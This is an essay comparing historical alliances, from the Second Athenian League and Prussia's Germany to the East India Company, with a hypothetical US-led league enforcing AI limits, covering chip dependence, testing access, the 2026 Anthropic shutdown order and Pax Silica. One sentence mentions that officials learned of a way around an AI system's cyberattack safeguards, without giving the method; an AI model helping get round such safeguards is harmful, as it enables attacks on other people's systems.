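A charter is meant to protect members by stating in advance what the leader may not do. Athens issued one of the most explicit in 377 BC, less than thirty years after it had lost its first empire. Sparta then dominated Greece and claimed to uphold a peace of 386 that guaranteed the Greek cities their autonomy. But when the Spartans acquitted one of their commanders who had tried to seize Athens' port, Athens responded by inviting other states to join a defensive league against Sparta.

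*Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC*, published by Attic Inscriptions Online, translates the decree that historians usually call the Decree of Aristoteles, after the man who proposed it. Under it, every member would remain free, keep whatever constitution it liked, receive no garrison or governor, and pay no tribute. Athens gave up all public and private Athenian property in members' territory and barred Athenians from acquiring houses or land there in future, whether by purchase, as security for a loan or in any other way.

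The decree also let anyone from an allied state report an Athenian who broke the ban on landholding to the allies' own council, which would sell the property, give half the proceeds to the informer and keep the rest for the allies in common. Anyone who proposed to undo any part of the decree would lose his civic rights and property and stand trial before "the Athenians and the allies", who could exile him or put him to death.

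Rhodes and Osborne, in *Greek Historical Inscriptions, 404–323 BC*, read the charter's promises as a list of things Athens had done to members of the Delian League. The penalties also broke with the past, because in the fifth century Athens had claimed the right to exile people from allied territory on its own authority. Each ally had one vote in the allies' council, which met in Athens and took part in the league's decisions alongside the Athenian assembly.

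The charter does not define Athens' powers as leader, though a lost earlier document may have done so, and it has no procedure for leaving. In practice Athens alone decided whom to admit. Even so, the offer attracted new members. The league had only six when Athens issued the decree, and the list on the stone eventually grew to about 58. One ancient writer gives a total of 70 and another 75.

### Which promises Athens kept

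Of the charter's promises, Athens kept the one about land best. Rhodes and Osborne know of no case in which Athens broke it towards a state on the list. In the 360s Athens sent settlers to Samos, which it had taken from the Persians, and to Potidaea in the north, but neither was on the list. Some historians think Athens never extended the charter's promises to states that joined after it stopped adding names to the list, probably in 375. Rhodes and Osborne see no such formal limit.

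Athens never collected anything called *phoros*, the old word for tribute, but by 373 at the latest it was collecting *syntaxeis*, or "contributions". The new name looks suspicious, though the league did need money. Its founders may have expected each member to pay for its own forces, and a fleet that fought every year could not be funded that way. The procedure also differed in at least one case, when the allies' council set the amounts. If the council regularly did so, the members were paying dues they had voted on themselves, but if Athens told it what to approve, only the name had changed. The surviving evidence does not show which was more usual.

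Athens broke its promise about garrisons within three years, when it put one in Abdera, on the Thracian coast, in 375. It later arranged for garrisons on the island of Cephallenia, off western Greece, and sent three Athenian overseers there until the war in that region ended. Its supporters on Cephallenia presumably agreed, and the allies' council may have approved, but the promise made no exception for garrisons that had such consent.

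The treaty under which Chalcis joined may show how Athens could make exceptions to the ban on garrisons and other impositions. It repeated the ban but added the words "contrary to the resolutions of the allies". Rhodes and Osborne note that the phrase could mean that these impositions would always violate the resolutions, or that they were forbidden only if the allies had not authorised them. The phrase may originally have had the first meaning, and Athens may later have used the second.

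Athens also violated the members' right to choose their own constitutions at least once. In about 361 the Athenian general Chares intervened in the internal politics of Corcyra, an island state that had joined in the 370s, and this damaged Athens' reputation.

The league outlasted its original purpose. Thebes broke Spartan power in 371, and two years later Athens allied itself with Sparta, the state it had recruited the other members to oppose. Athens did not release the members or stop collecting contributions. *Isocrates, IG ii2 43, Greek Propaganda and Imperialism* (2016) concludes that founding the league soon revived Athenian imperialism.

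In 357 Chios, Rhodes, Cos and Byzantium revolted, with support from Mausolus, who governed part of Asia Minor for Persia. The charter had offered other states membership on the same terms as Chios, which was now fighting to leave. Athens used force against the rebels and lost at sea. In 355, with Persia threatening to intervene, it accepted their independence. *The Second Athenian League* (2016) notes that many other members left before or during the war, and that scholars still disagree about why.

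The charter did not stop Athens from trying to hold members by force. The rebels broke away because they had a foreign backer and still had warships, which most members of the Delian League had given up, and because Athens was much poorer than in 440 BC. Unlike the Samians, they also revolted together.

### How Prussia's lead became law

Prussia shows how a charter can favour the strongest member. The German Confederation, founded in 1815, was a loose league of 39 states, the largest being Austria and Prussia. Its founding act let members take their disputes to a court, a procedure Zollmann (2016) examines in *Austrägalgerichtsbarkeit*.

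In 1834 Prussia and many other German states formed a customs union without Austria. Its rules protected the smaller members well. Each had a veto on common decisions, and they divided the revenue by population, which gave many of them more than they could have collected alone. But the treaties ran for fixed terms, and in the 1850s and again in the 1860s Prussia threatened not to renew them unless the others accepted its trade policy. A veto was of little use to a government that needed the union to continue. An exit test applied only to departing members would miss this kind of pressure, because here the leader was threatening to leave.

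Economic dependence on Prussia did not make the smaller German states follow it into war. When Prussia quarrelled with Austria in 1866, a majority in the German Confederation's assembly voted to mobilise against Prussia, which then declared the Confederation at an end. Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover and Württemberg all fought on Austria's side, although they belonged to the customs union with Prussia. Prussia won within seven weeks and annexed several of its opponents, including Hanover. The Confederation's rules had lasted for half a century, but they failed as soon as one of its two strongest members was ready to fight the rest.

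Prussia then built a new league in the north. The Library of Congress's *150-Year Anniversary of the Adoption of the Constitution of the North German Confederation* (2017) describes an initial military alliance with 15 other states under the Prussian king's command. The alliance was to last only a year unless its members formed a federal state first. Prussia had about four-fifths of the territory, and according to the article, the small states had no choice but to join. They debated a constitution based on a Prussian draft, an elected parliament adopted it, and it took effect in July 1867.

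Each state's government had votes in a Federal Council. Prussia had 17 of the 43, far fewer than its size would have justified, but it had gained most of them by conquest. The council kept the old Confederation's allocation of votes, under which Prussia had held only four. The other 13 had belonged to Hanover and the other states Prussia had just annexed.

The southern states joined during the war with France in 1870 and 1871, and the league became the German Empire. German History in Documents and Images' *Constitution of the German Empire (April 16, 1871)* gives Prussia the same 17 votes in a council with 58 votes in total.

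| | 1867 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the Federal Council | 43 | 58 |
| Prussia's votes | 17 (40%) | 17 (29%) |
| Prussia's share of the territory | About four-fifths | About five-eighths |
| Further votes Prussia needed for an ordinary decision | 5 | 12 |
| Votes that could block an amendment | 15 | 14 |

The figure of 12 for 1871 depends on Prussia's right to break ties, because 12 votes added to Prussia's 17 make exactly half of the 58. Prussia could usually get those votes. Seventeen of the smallest states had one vote each, and Balfour notes in *Second Reich 1871–1918* that Prussian territory completely surrounded twelve of the smaller states.

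The rule on amendments protected the weaker members as well as Prussia. Bavaria had six votes, and Saxony and Württemberg had four each, so together they had just enough votes to block a change that all the others wanted. A separate clause required a state's consent to any change in its special rights, such as Bavaria's control of its railways and postal service.

But Prussia's 17 votes could block any constitutional amendment, even if the other members cast all 41 of theirs for it, and the unamended constitution already gave Prussia the most important powers. Its king was permanently German Emperor. He commanded a single army, whose soldiers swore to obey him, and appointed the chancellor, who ran the council's business. He needed the council's consent to declare war unless someone had attacked Germany. Prussia could also block changes to military arrangements and the main taxes.

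The German states kept their own rulers and much of their own law, and their citizens elected a common parliament, so they were not subjects in the way that Athens' allies had become. By Ikenberry's reasoning, Prussia gave up little to win their cooperation when it accepted fewer votes than it could have demanded. The rules that made its concessions hard to withdraw also protected its leading position from any later majority.

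### Telling a working safeguard from a weak leader

A leader may leave its allies alone because a safeguard restrains it, or because it lacks the strength or desire to coerce them. Athens' defeat in 355 is weak evidence that its charter protected the allies, because Athens had tried to use force and failed. Better evidence would come from a leader that kept a promise it had both the power and a motive to break. The evidence would be stronger if, at about the same time, the same leader broke a promise to someone who lacked the safeguard.

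The ban on Athenian landholding comes close to meeting this standard. In the 360s Athens was strong enough to seize land for settlers at Samos and Potidaea, yet it apparently took none from members on the list. Loyalty could explain the difference, since Athens had captured Samos from an enemy, while most of the listed members were loyal. But some of the listed cities on Ceos, an island near Athens, revolted in the late 360s. Athens put the revolt down and made certain lawsuits there subject to appeal in Athens. There is no record that it sent settlers, although it had done so after Hestiaea revolted in 446.

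The ban may have held because a house or a farm is easy to identify, the allies themselves judged each case, and an informer could become rich by reporting one. The promise about garrisons had no similar means of enforcement. A garrison also served the Athenian state in an emergency and often had supporters inside the city it occupied, so fewer people had both a reason to object and a way to do so.

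Comparing Rome's Italian allies with its overseas provinces helps show whether allied armies protect weaker members. From the third century BC, Rome took regular taxes from Sicily, and later from Spain, but none from the Italians, who supplied half its army. It did not start taxing them even after it destroyed Carthage in 146 BC and had no serious rival left, though it was certainly strong enough to try. The comparison is imperfect, because Sicilians had paid similar taxes to earlier rulers and the Italians lived close enough to Rome to be dangerous. Even so, it suggests that a leader will keep honouring its terms for as long as it needs what its allies supply, and that an ally's soldiers protect that ally less once the leader can find troops elsewhere.

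The German constitution had fewer real tests. In 1877 Bismarck, the chancellor, wanted the new imperial court of appeal in Berlin, but the Federal Council chose Leipzig. Parliament confirmed the choice by 213 votes to 142. The Spectator called the decision Prussia's "first severe defeat" in imperial affairs, and Prussia accepted it although nobody could have forced it to. But the stakes were low. The same report suggested that Bismarck did not care much about the outcome, and a week later the magazine doubted the vote mattered as much as some English newspapers had assumed.

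Losing a vote on the size of the army or the taxes that paid for it would have tested Prussia's restraint much more. But under the constitution, the other states could not change either without Prussia's consent.

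## Whether AI would let the most capable state take over a league that enforces limits

Rome honoured its terms with the Italians for as long as it needed their soldiers. With enough AI systems and robots, a leading state might eventually need very little from its allies. The United States has not reached that point. Its companies build the strongest AI systems, but they rely on other countries for minerals, memory chips and the machines that make advanced chips. Its allies rely on American chips and AI systems. Whether AI speeds up or blocks a takeover depends largely on whether the leading state or its allies can end their dependence first.

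### Chips, access and inspection

In a league that enforces AI limits, chips are the closest equivalent to ships. An ally that owns a data centre can run it without anyone's permission, unless the chips need regular approval to keep working. But newer chips soon outclass older ones, so the leader can weaken an ally by refusing to sell it new chips, without seizing the ones it has. Suppose an ally holds 10 per cent of the league's computing power when the leader cuts off its supply. If the other members' computing power doubles every year, the ally's share falls to 5.3 per cent after one year and 1.4 per cent after three.

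Many countries own few advanced chips and pay to use American AI systems over the internet. This resembles commutation, because the customer saves the cost of building its own system and its money helps an American company build the next one. The customer pays voluntarily and gets a useful service in return, so the fee isn't tribute. But the customer's engineers get less practice, and if the leader cuts off access, the customer has no system left to run.

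A league that enforced limits on AI would also need to know who was obeying them. Greek cities could count the triremes in a harbour, and the naval powers of 1922 could watch one another's shipyards. But nobody outside an AI company can tell what an unreleased system can do unless the company lets them test it, and the company's government can discourage it from allowing tests.

In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other large companies to stop giving their systems to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The institute, a government body, had been testing American systems before their release. Officials argued that the United States should test them first because the developers were American. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's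 access to its new Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

The interruption lasted only about two weeks, and Washington had made a request rather than an order. Still, the episode showed that one of America's closest allies, with its own specialist testing institute, could examine American systems only as long as Washington did not object. In a league with binding limits, a leader with that power could hide its violations from the other members.

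Weaker members would be safer with a limit on chips than with a limit on what AI systems can do, because they can check chips without the leader's help. But a leader with the best researchers could still gain an advantage through better methods, which counting chips would not reveal.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest AI systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both systems for every customer to be sure of complying. An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*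 (2026).

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public systems could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders had little basis for judging who was right, since the government had given even Anthropic only verbal evidence.

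Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access. If a league on AI limits worked like this, one member would decide that a system was dangerous, based on evidence the others had not seen, and enforce the decision within hours.

Anthropic restored the two systems on 1 July, after 19 days. Its older systems had stayed available, so most foreign users only fell back by one generation. A state that had rebuilt its hospitals or its army around the newest system would have been worse off.

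Allied leaders saw the order mainly as a warning about dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify". He also said that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The South Korean report *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) describes allies concluding that they urgently needed their own AI because Washington could cut them off at any time.

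Others asked for an exemption. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted European access to the most advanced systems and raised the matter with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). That week the leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to leading American systems (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

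Such a scheme would help the countries it admitted but could weaken the allies as a group. Like Chios and Lesbos when Samos revolted, an ally with privileged access would have something to lose by siding with allies that had none.

The order is much better evidence of what the United States could do than of any wish to coerce its allies, since it applied to friends and enemies alike and Washington made no demand of any foreign government. It also harmed the United States, because Americans lost the systems too. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American developers can have their main products suspended with little warning. A government that could shut out one country's users and leave everyone else connected would do itself much less harm. Reliable checks on users' identity and location would make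 that possible, and inspectors would want similar checks to enforce AI limits.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It does not enforce limits on AI, but it shows the terms on which the United States organises its allies around the materials and machines that such limits would have to control.

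Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration when the initiative began in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Counts of the later membership differ slightly. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, after a summit in June 2026. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, gives 25 signatories by August.

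The *Pax Silica Declaration* states its members' shared hopes for investment, trusted suppliers and protection against unfair trade, but it sets up no council, votes, common fund or procedure for leaving. On the technologies behind AI, members promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The United States could therefore cut off a member without clearly breaking its word. The Second Athenian League at least had a list of specific promises by Athens, so its members could tell if Athens broke one.

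At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is nearly the opposite of limiting AI. Ten countries joined Pax Silica itself that week, even though the order against Anthropic was still in force and had just shown how quickly Washington could withdraw access. They may have thought that members would get better treatment next time, or that they had no better supplier. Either way, they acted much like the Greek cities that joined Athens' second league while people still remembered the fate of the first.

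In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning the declaration's 35 signatories not to join China's rival AI organisation as well (reprinted in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*). *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the message as an instruction to pick a side. The draft describes signing the declaration as a commitment that a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

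Reuters could not determine when the United States meant to send the letter or whether officials would change it first, and the State Department would not comment. So the draft is evidence of what some officials wanted, not of settled policy.

By Doyle's standard, telling allies which international bodies they may join is a step towards hegemony, because it concerns their foreign policy. It is not yet empire, because the threatened penalty was exclusion from the group, the same punishment the Hanseatic towns used on Cologne, and a state that accepted it would still govern itself. How much exclusion hurts depends on what the group controls. At present, members mostly gain access to joint investment projects. If Pax Silica came to decide who could buy advanced chips, exclusion would resemble Pericles' decision to close the Athenian empire's harbours to Megara.

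On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on closer cooperation. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and communications, and proposed five working groups. Each government would still enforce its own rules. A common list is a small step, but whoever has the most influence over it can affect what every member sells and to whom.

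Washington has offered money to this group and has not collected any from it. The State Department announced in March that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), but the records the article examined did not show how much of this the government had spent. The department also invited bids for an AI system to check sensitive cargo, starting in Panama. It proposed to spend up to $50 million, but the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0.

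Financially, Pax Silica is closer to NATO than to the Delian League. But the cargo system matters more than its budget suggests. It would combine customs declarations, manifests and shipping records, and help decide which shipments got through quickly, though customs decisions would remain subject to national law. A league enforcing AI limits would need a very similar system to track chips, and a leader that ran it would know more about the members' trade than they knew about the leader's.

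Land has also long caused trouble between leaders and allies. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). A site that a host government invites is very different from the farms that Athens confiscated on Euboea, but it would be a sign of empire if the leader's law applied there or the host could not close it.

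### How far ahead the United States is

Private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China. That is a ratio of 23 to 1, but the Chinese figure omits much of the state funding. If the true Chinese total were ten times as large, the ratio would still be 2.3 to 1. Investment is also only an indirect measure of power. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite the funding gap, so either the figures leave out a great deal or more funding produces less of a lead than one would expect.

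The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best public American systems. For a country worried about dependence, an open-weight model is the nearest thing to a fleet of its own, because the developer cannot take back a copy that runs on somebody else's chips. But the country still needs the chips, and it has no guarantee that the next version will be free. Reuters reported in August that China was itself considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading systems.

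Public systems also understate the American lead. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had systems far more powerful than the ones they sold. Chinese companies may be holding systems back too, so outsiders can't measure the true gap. If safety concerns keep the strongest systems inside the companies for longer, the hidden part of the lead will grow, and the allies will be comparing themselves with outdated products.

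A lead of a few months may be small or enormous, depending on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the effective computing power of the best systems, meaning raw computation adjusted for better methods, grows by a factor *g* each year. The leader then has *g*^(*m*/12) times as much as a developer *m* months behind. Scher and colleagues' estimate for better methods alone corresponds to a *g* of 3. The other two rates in the table are hypothetical.

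| Yearly growth in effective computing power | Leader's advantage if the follower is 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

If growth sped up from threefold a year to 100-fold, a follower would have to cut its delay from six months to about six weeks just to keep the leader's advantage at 1.7-fold. This is the main way AI could speed up a takeover. The members of the Delian League had at least a decade to notice what was happening. Members of a league on AI could see the delay hold steady at six months and think nothing had changed, while the leader's advantage grew from 1.7-fold to tenfold.

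Ten times as much effective computing power would not necessarily give a state ten times as much military or political power. But the calculation also shows why AI limits would protect weaker members. If a limit slowed growth from 100 times a year to 3 times, a state with a six-month lead would have 1.7 times as much effective computing power as the follower instead of 10 times, even if the lead stayed at six months.

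The allies' strongest check on the leader is their place in the chip supply chain. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, points to the bottleneck at ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. Most of Athens' allies had less leverage. A city with ten ships could do little unless other cities joined it, but a country that makes an irreplaceable machine can cut off a supply by itself. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers have described Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce such bottlenecks. They presumably had outsiders such as China in mind, but a member that controls a bottleneck could also use it against the leader.

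One difficulty with relying on ASML as a check on the United States is that a Dutch embargo would take effect slowly. Factories that already have ASML's machines would keep making chips for some time, while the United States can cut off access to an AI system in an afternoon. The United States would therefore have the advantage in a dispute that lasted weeks, though its allies might have it in one that lasted years.

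The other difficulty is that the leader can look for other suppliers. Pax Silica's members want to reduce "excessive dependencies", chiefly on China, but if the United States had several suppliers of everything, it would also need each ally less. Elcano adds that Europe has weakened its own bargaining power by failing to agree on a semiconductor policy. The think tank links this to the American national security strategy, which in its reading treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

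The State Department said in November that no country could secure the foundations of advanced AI alone. This acknowledgment that the United States needs partners for now is some of the best evidence against an early takeover. The evidence would be much weaker if AI systems learned to design and build the chipmaking machines that ASML makes now.

### What a rival league does to members

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding members. He promoted China's open-weight technology there as a challenge to American influence. As of August, Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in advanced technology, was the only country known to have joined both the organization and Pax Silica.

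Members of a league can leave for a rival league if there is one, as Sparta's allies could with Argos in 421 BC. Kazakhstan, for example, borders China and has minerals the United States wants, so both countries have a reason to offer it good terms.

But a rival also makes losing a member more damaging to the leader. Suppose the American group has 60 units of power and the Chinese group has 40. If a member with 5 units leaves the American group and stays neutral, the American lead falls from 20 to 15. If that member joins China's group instead, the totals are 55 and 45, and the lead falls to 10. Joining the rival reduces the lead by twice as much, so the leader should be willing to devote up to twice the resources to preventing it, through better terms or threats.

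The draft letter's reasoning is the same as that of the Athenian envoys at Sparta, who feared that departing allies would join the other side. Officials hoped to deny resources to China, and they thought those resources could reach China through members of both groups.

Past leaders have treated members differently under this pressure. The United States treated France much better than Guatemala during the Cold War, probably because it had more to lose by coercing France. A rival league therefore probably helps members most if they have something scarce to sell, as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea do. It may make matters worse for members with little to offer except their vote or land.

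A member that changes sides also just gets a different leader. China could withhold its AI systems, as it has already restricted exports of critical minerals in its tariff dispute with the United States. Chinese officials and newspapers describe China's approach as open, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the ten signatories of "building an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Most of the Greek cities that listened to similar complaints about Athens ended up under oligarchies set up by the Spartan commander Lysander.

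Two rival leagues would also make AI limits harder to agree on. Each leader would fear that limiting its own members would help the other side, so any effective limit would have to bind both leagues. If the leagues merged to enforce it, members would lose the option of switching leagues just as the leaders gained the right to inspect them. The two leaders' distrust of each other would then protect the members, as it would under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

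Smaller states also want more from a league than safety. The United Nations held a global dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026, after consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A leader that offered chips and AI systems could therefore attract many states to a league that enforces limits, and their dependence on that technology could later keep them from leaving.

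### The American and Chinese talks

The two strongest states have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on limits. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The channel could keep either state from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it gives neither a right to inspect the other.

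President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

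An unwritten promise about what another country does inside its armed forces is extremely hard to check, so the talks are more useful as evidence of interest. Each government apparently sees some danger that it cannot remove by getting ahead, and Scher and colleagues think this condition could bring rivals into one coalition.

The allies had no part in these agreements between the two presidents. If the agreements led to real limits, the other states would be joining a league whose terms the two leaders had already settled. Their best chance to ask for better terms would be before they signed, as it was for the Greek cities in 478 BC.

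### Warning signs for a league on AI limits

A league can measure the five signs that it is becoming an empire. The thresholds in the table are judgements, and a league could set them lower if its members wanted an earlier warning.

| Sign | What to measure | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Force against a member that leaves | What a departing member loses, and how soon | It loses chips it already owns although it still obeys the limits |
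| Leader controls the common resources | Share of members' chips that would work for a year without the leader's approval | The share falls below half |
| Members could no longer resist together | Leader's share of the league's computing power, and its lead measured as a ratio | It has more than the other members combined, or the ratio rises two years running |
| Council gone or powerless | Votes the leader has lost and obeyed, and inspections of its own sites | It ignores a vote, or inspectors visit it less often than its share of chips implies |
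| Leader judges cases and sets rules inside member states | Domestic laws that members changed under threat of losing access, and sites where the leader's law applies | Either number rises on matters unrelated to AI limits |

Inspections are the easiest measure to test. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of the league's chips, and inspectors choose 100 sites at random, weighted by the number of chips at each site. About 60 of the visits should be to the leader's sites. Chance would produce 45 or fewer only about once in 500 times, so a result that low would be strong evidence that somebody was steering the inspectors away. A league could publish the number of visits to the leader's sites every year without revealing secrets about the sites.

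Lost votes are harder to interpret. A leader that never loses a vote may have a powerless council, or it may be proposing only what the others already want. The members could learn more by recording which proposals the leader changed or dropped after they objected.

The United States' treatment of its allies already gives some cause for concern on two of these measures. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users without notice, and in September it interfered with an ally's ability to test American systems. It reversed both decisions within weeks. There is no evidence yet on the exit test, because no member is known to have left Pax Silica or lost anything for joining China's organisation.

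The leader's share of computing power is probably the most urgent sign to watch, even though the United States may already be past the threshold in any league without China. The other signs are all things the leader does, and a large enough lead in computing power would let it do any of them later, when the members might have no means of objecting.

### What would settle the question

The best evidence that a state leading in AI would keep its promises would be the United States stopping an American company that a foreign inspector had found exceeding a limit, even though this reduced the American lead over China. The same test would apply to China. Nothing close to this has happened.

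Smaller tests could come sooner. If the United States restricts a new AI system again, one test will be whether members of Pax Silica get notice, a hearing or an exemption that they can rely on. If it sends the letter in some form, Kazakhstan's treatment will show what an excluded state loses. If a state stayed in both groups and kept its investment, that would be good evidence that the rival league protects its members, while losing access to chips it had already paid for would be evidence against.

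Researchers could also measure the two kinds of dependence directly, by finding out how long American chip production could continue without new Dutch machines and South Korean memory, and how long each ally's hospitals, banks and armed forces could work without American AI. If an ally could manage for two years and the United States for only one, that ally would have real bargaining power. Researchers would have to update the numbers often, since a single advance in automated manufacturing could change them.

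The hardest thing to establish is whether AI will keep speeding up its own development. If it does, a lead of a few months could become decisive before any of these tests produced a result. If progress slows or spreads quickly, the members would have years to watch how the leader behaves and change the terms. An ally that cannot tell which will happen may not get another chance to ask for its own chips and inspectors, so it has good reason to insist on them before it signs.

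## Whether the ruler could be a company

Companies build and run the most capable AI systems, so a country that wants its own chips and inspectors may have to bargain with a company as well as a government. The strongest member of a league on AI limits could therefore be a firm, or a state that depends on one. The main precedent is the English East India Company, a trading firm founded in 1600. By the 1850s it controlled most of India through its own officials and allied princes.

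### How the Company gained control of its allies

The East India Company acquired tax revenue and an army, which trading firms normally lack. In 1765, after the Company had won a series of wars, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The taxes paid for the army, which had grown to nearly 200,000 men by 1803. The Company hired out part of this army to Indian rulers under treaties known as subsidiary alliances.

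A ruler who signed a subsidiary alliance with the British East India Company paid for Company troops to protect him and let them live in his territory, often near his capital. He dismissed any other Europeans in his service, dealt with foreign states only through the Company, and accepted a British official called the Resident at his court. The Company largely decided how many troops he needed and what they cost. If he could not pay, he gave up land, which left him with less money for his own troops. As with commutation at Athens, the ally's money paid for a force that someone else controlled, but the Company's force was also stationed in the ally's country.

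Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, joined because its ruler, the Nizam, feared his neighbours. The Marathas, a confederacy to the west, had defeated him in 1795, and he had since relied on troops under French officers. Telangana360's *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026) describes the treaty he made with the Company in September 1798, under which he dismissed the French and took in about 6,000 Company troops for 2,417,100 rupees a year.

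According to a manuscript essay, *The Marquess Wellesley K.G. in India*, the Nizam could not use the new troops against revolts over tribute inside Hyderabad, which the Marathas were encouraging, and he also feared a Maratha invasion. In October 1800 he signed a second treaty, which provided for eight battalions of infantry and two regiments of cavalry. To pay for them, he handed over land around Bellary and Cuddapah that he had gained by helping the Company defeat Mysore. He also had to consult the Company about his relations with other states. Mahipat Ram, one of his officials, lost his post when he later tried to build closer ties with the Marathas, and eventually left Hyderabad.

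Hyderabad ran up its worst debts later, paying for a separate body of troops under British officers. In 1853 the Nizam's government assigned the Company the revenues of Berar, a cotton-growing province, and of two other districts. The Nizam stayed loyal when much of northern India rebelled in 1857. *A Collection of Treaties Engagements and Sanads Relating to India* records that in return the British cancelled a debt of 5 million rupees and gave back the two districts, but they kept Berar.

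Awadh, a rich kingdom on the Ganges plain, lost more. It had been paying for Company troops since 1765, the year after the Company defeated its ruler. In January 1798 the Company replaced its ruler with Saadat Ali Khan. A month later he signed a treaty that raised his annual payments from about 5.6 million rupees to 7.6 million.

Lord Wellesley, the Company's governor-general, then sent Saadat Ali more troops than he had asked for and billed him for them. When Saadat Ali said he might be unable to pay, Wellesley demanded land as security. In November 1801 Saadat Ali gave up about half his kingdom, including Rohilkhand and Gorakhpur. The land yielded about 13.5 million rupees a year, nearly 80 per cent more than the payments agreed in 1798. Saadat Ali also had to disband most of his army and follow the Company's advice on governing the territory he kept.

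Awadh's rulers caused the Company little trouble for the next half-century, and lent it about 20 million rupees in 1814 and 1815, when it was at war with Nepal. The Company annexed the rest of the kingdom in 1856 anyway, saying that the king governed badly. The charge was partly true, but a ruler whom foreign troops protected from revolt had less reason to govern well. The king refused to sign away his powers, but by then he had no army that could defend them.

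By Doyle's standard, the Company was an imperial ruler in Awadh but close to a hegemon in Hyderabad, where the Nizam still ran most internal affairs. Neither state belonged to a league, because the Company made separate treaties with each ruler, as Rome did in Italy, and its control of their diplomacy made it hard for them to combine. The precedent therefore shows how a firm can take over allies one at a time, but it is weaker evidence about a firm that faces a common council.

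### What Parliament could and could not stop

The Company remained subject to the British government. In 1773 it was close to bankruptcy. Parliament lent it £1.4 million but also passed the Regulating Act, which put a governor-general and council in charge of the Company's Indian territories and made the directors show ministers their letters about revenue and military affairs. An act of 1784 set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could overrule the directors on war, diplomacy and taxation. In 1858, after the rebellion, Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown.

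The Company had one of the largest armies in the world but could not have used it to stop this. The directors lived in London, and the Company needed Parliament to renew its powers periodically so that it could keep governing India. The army's officers were mostly British and would probably have refused to fight their own government.

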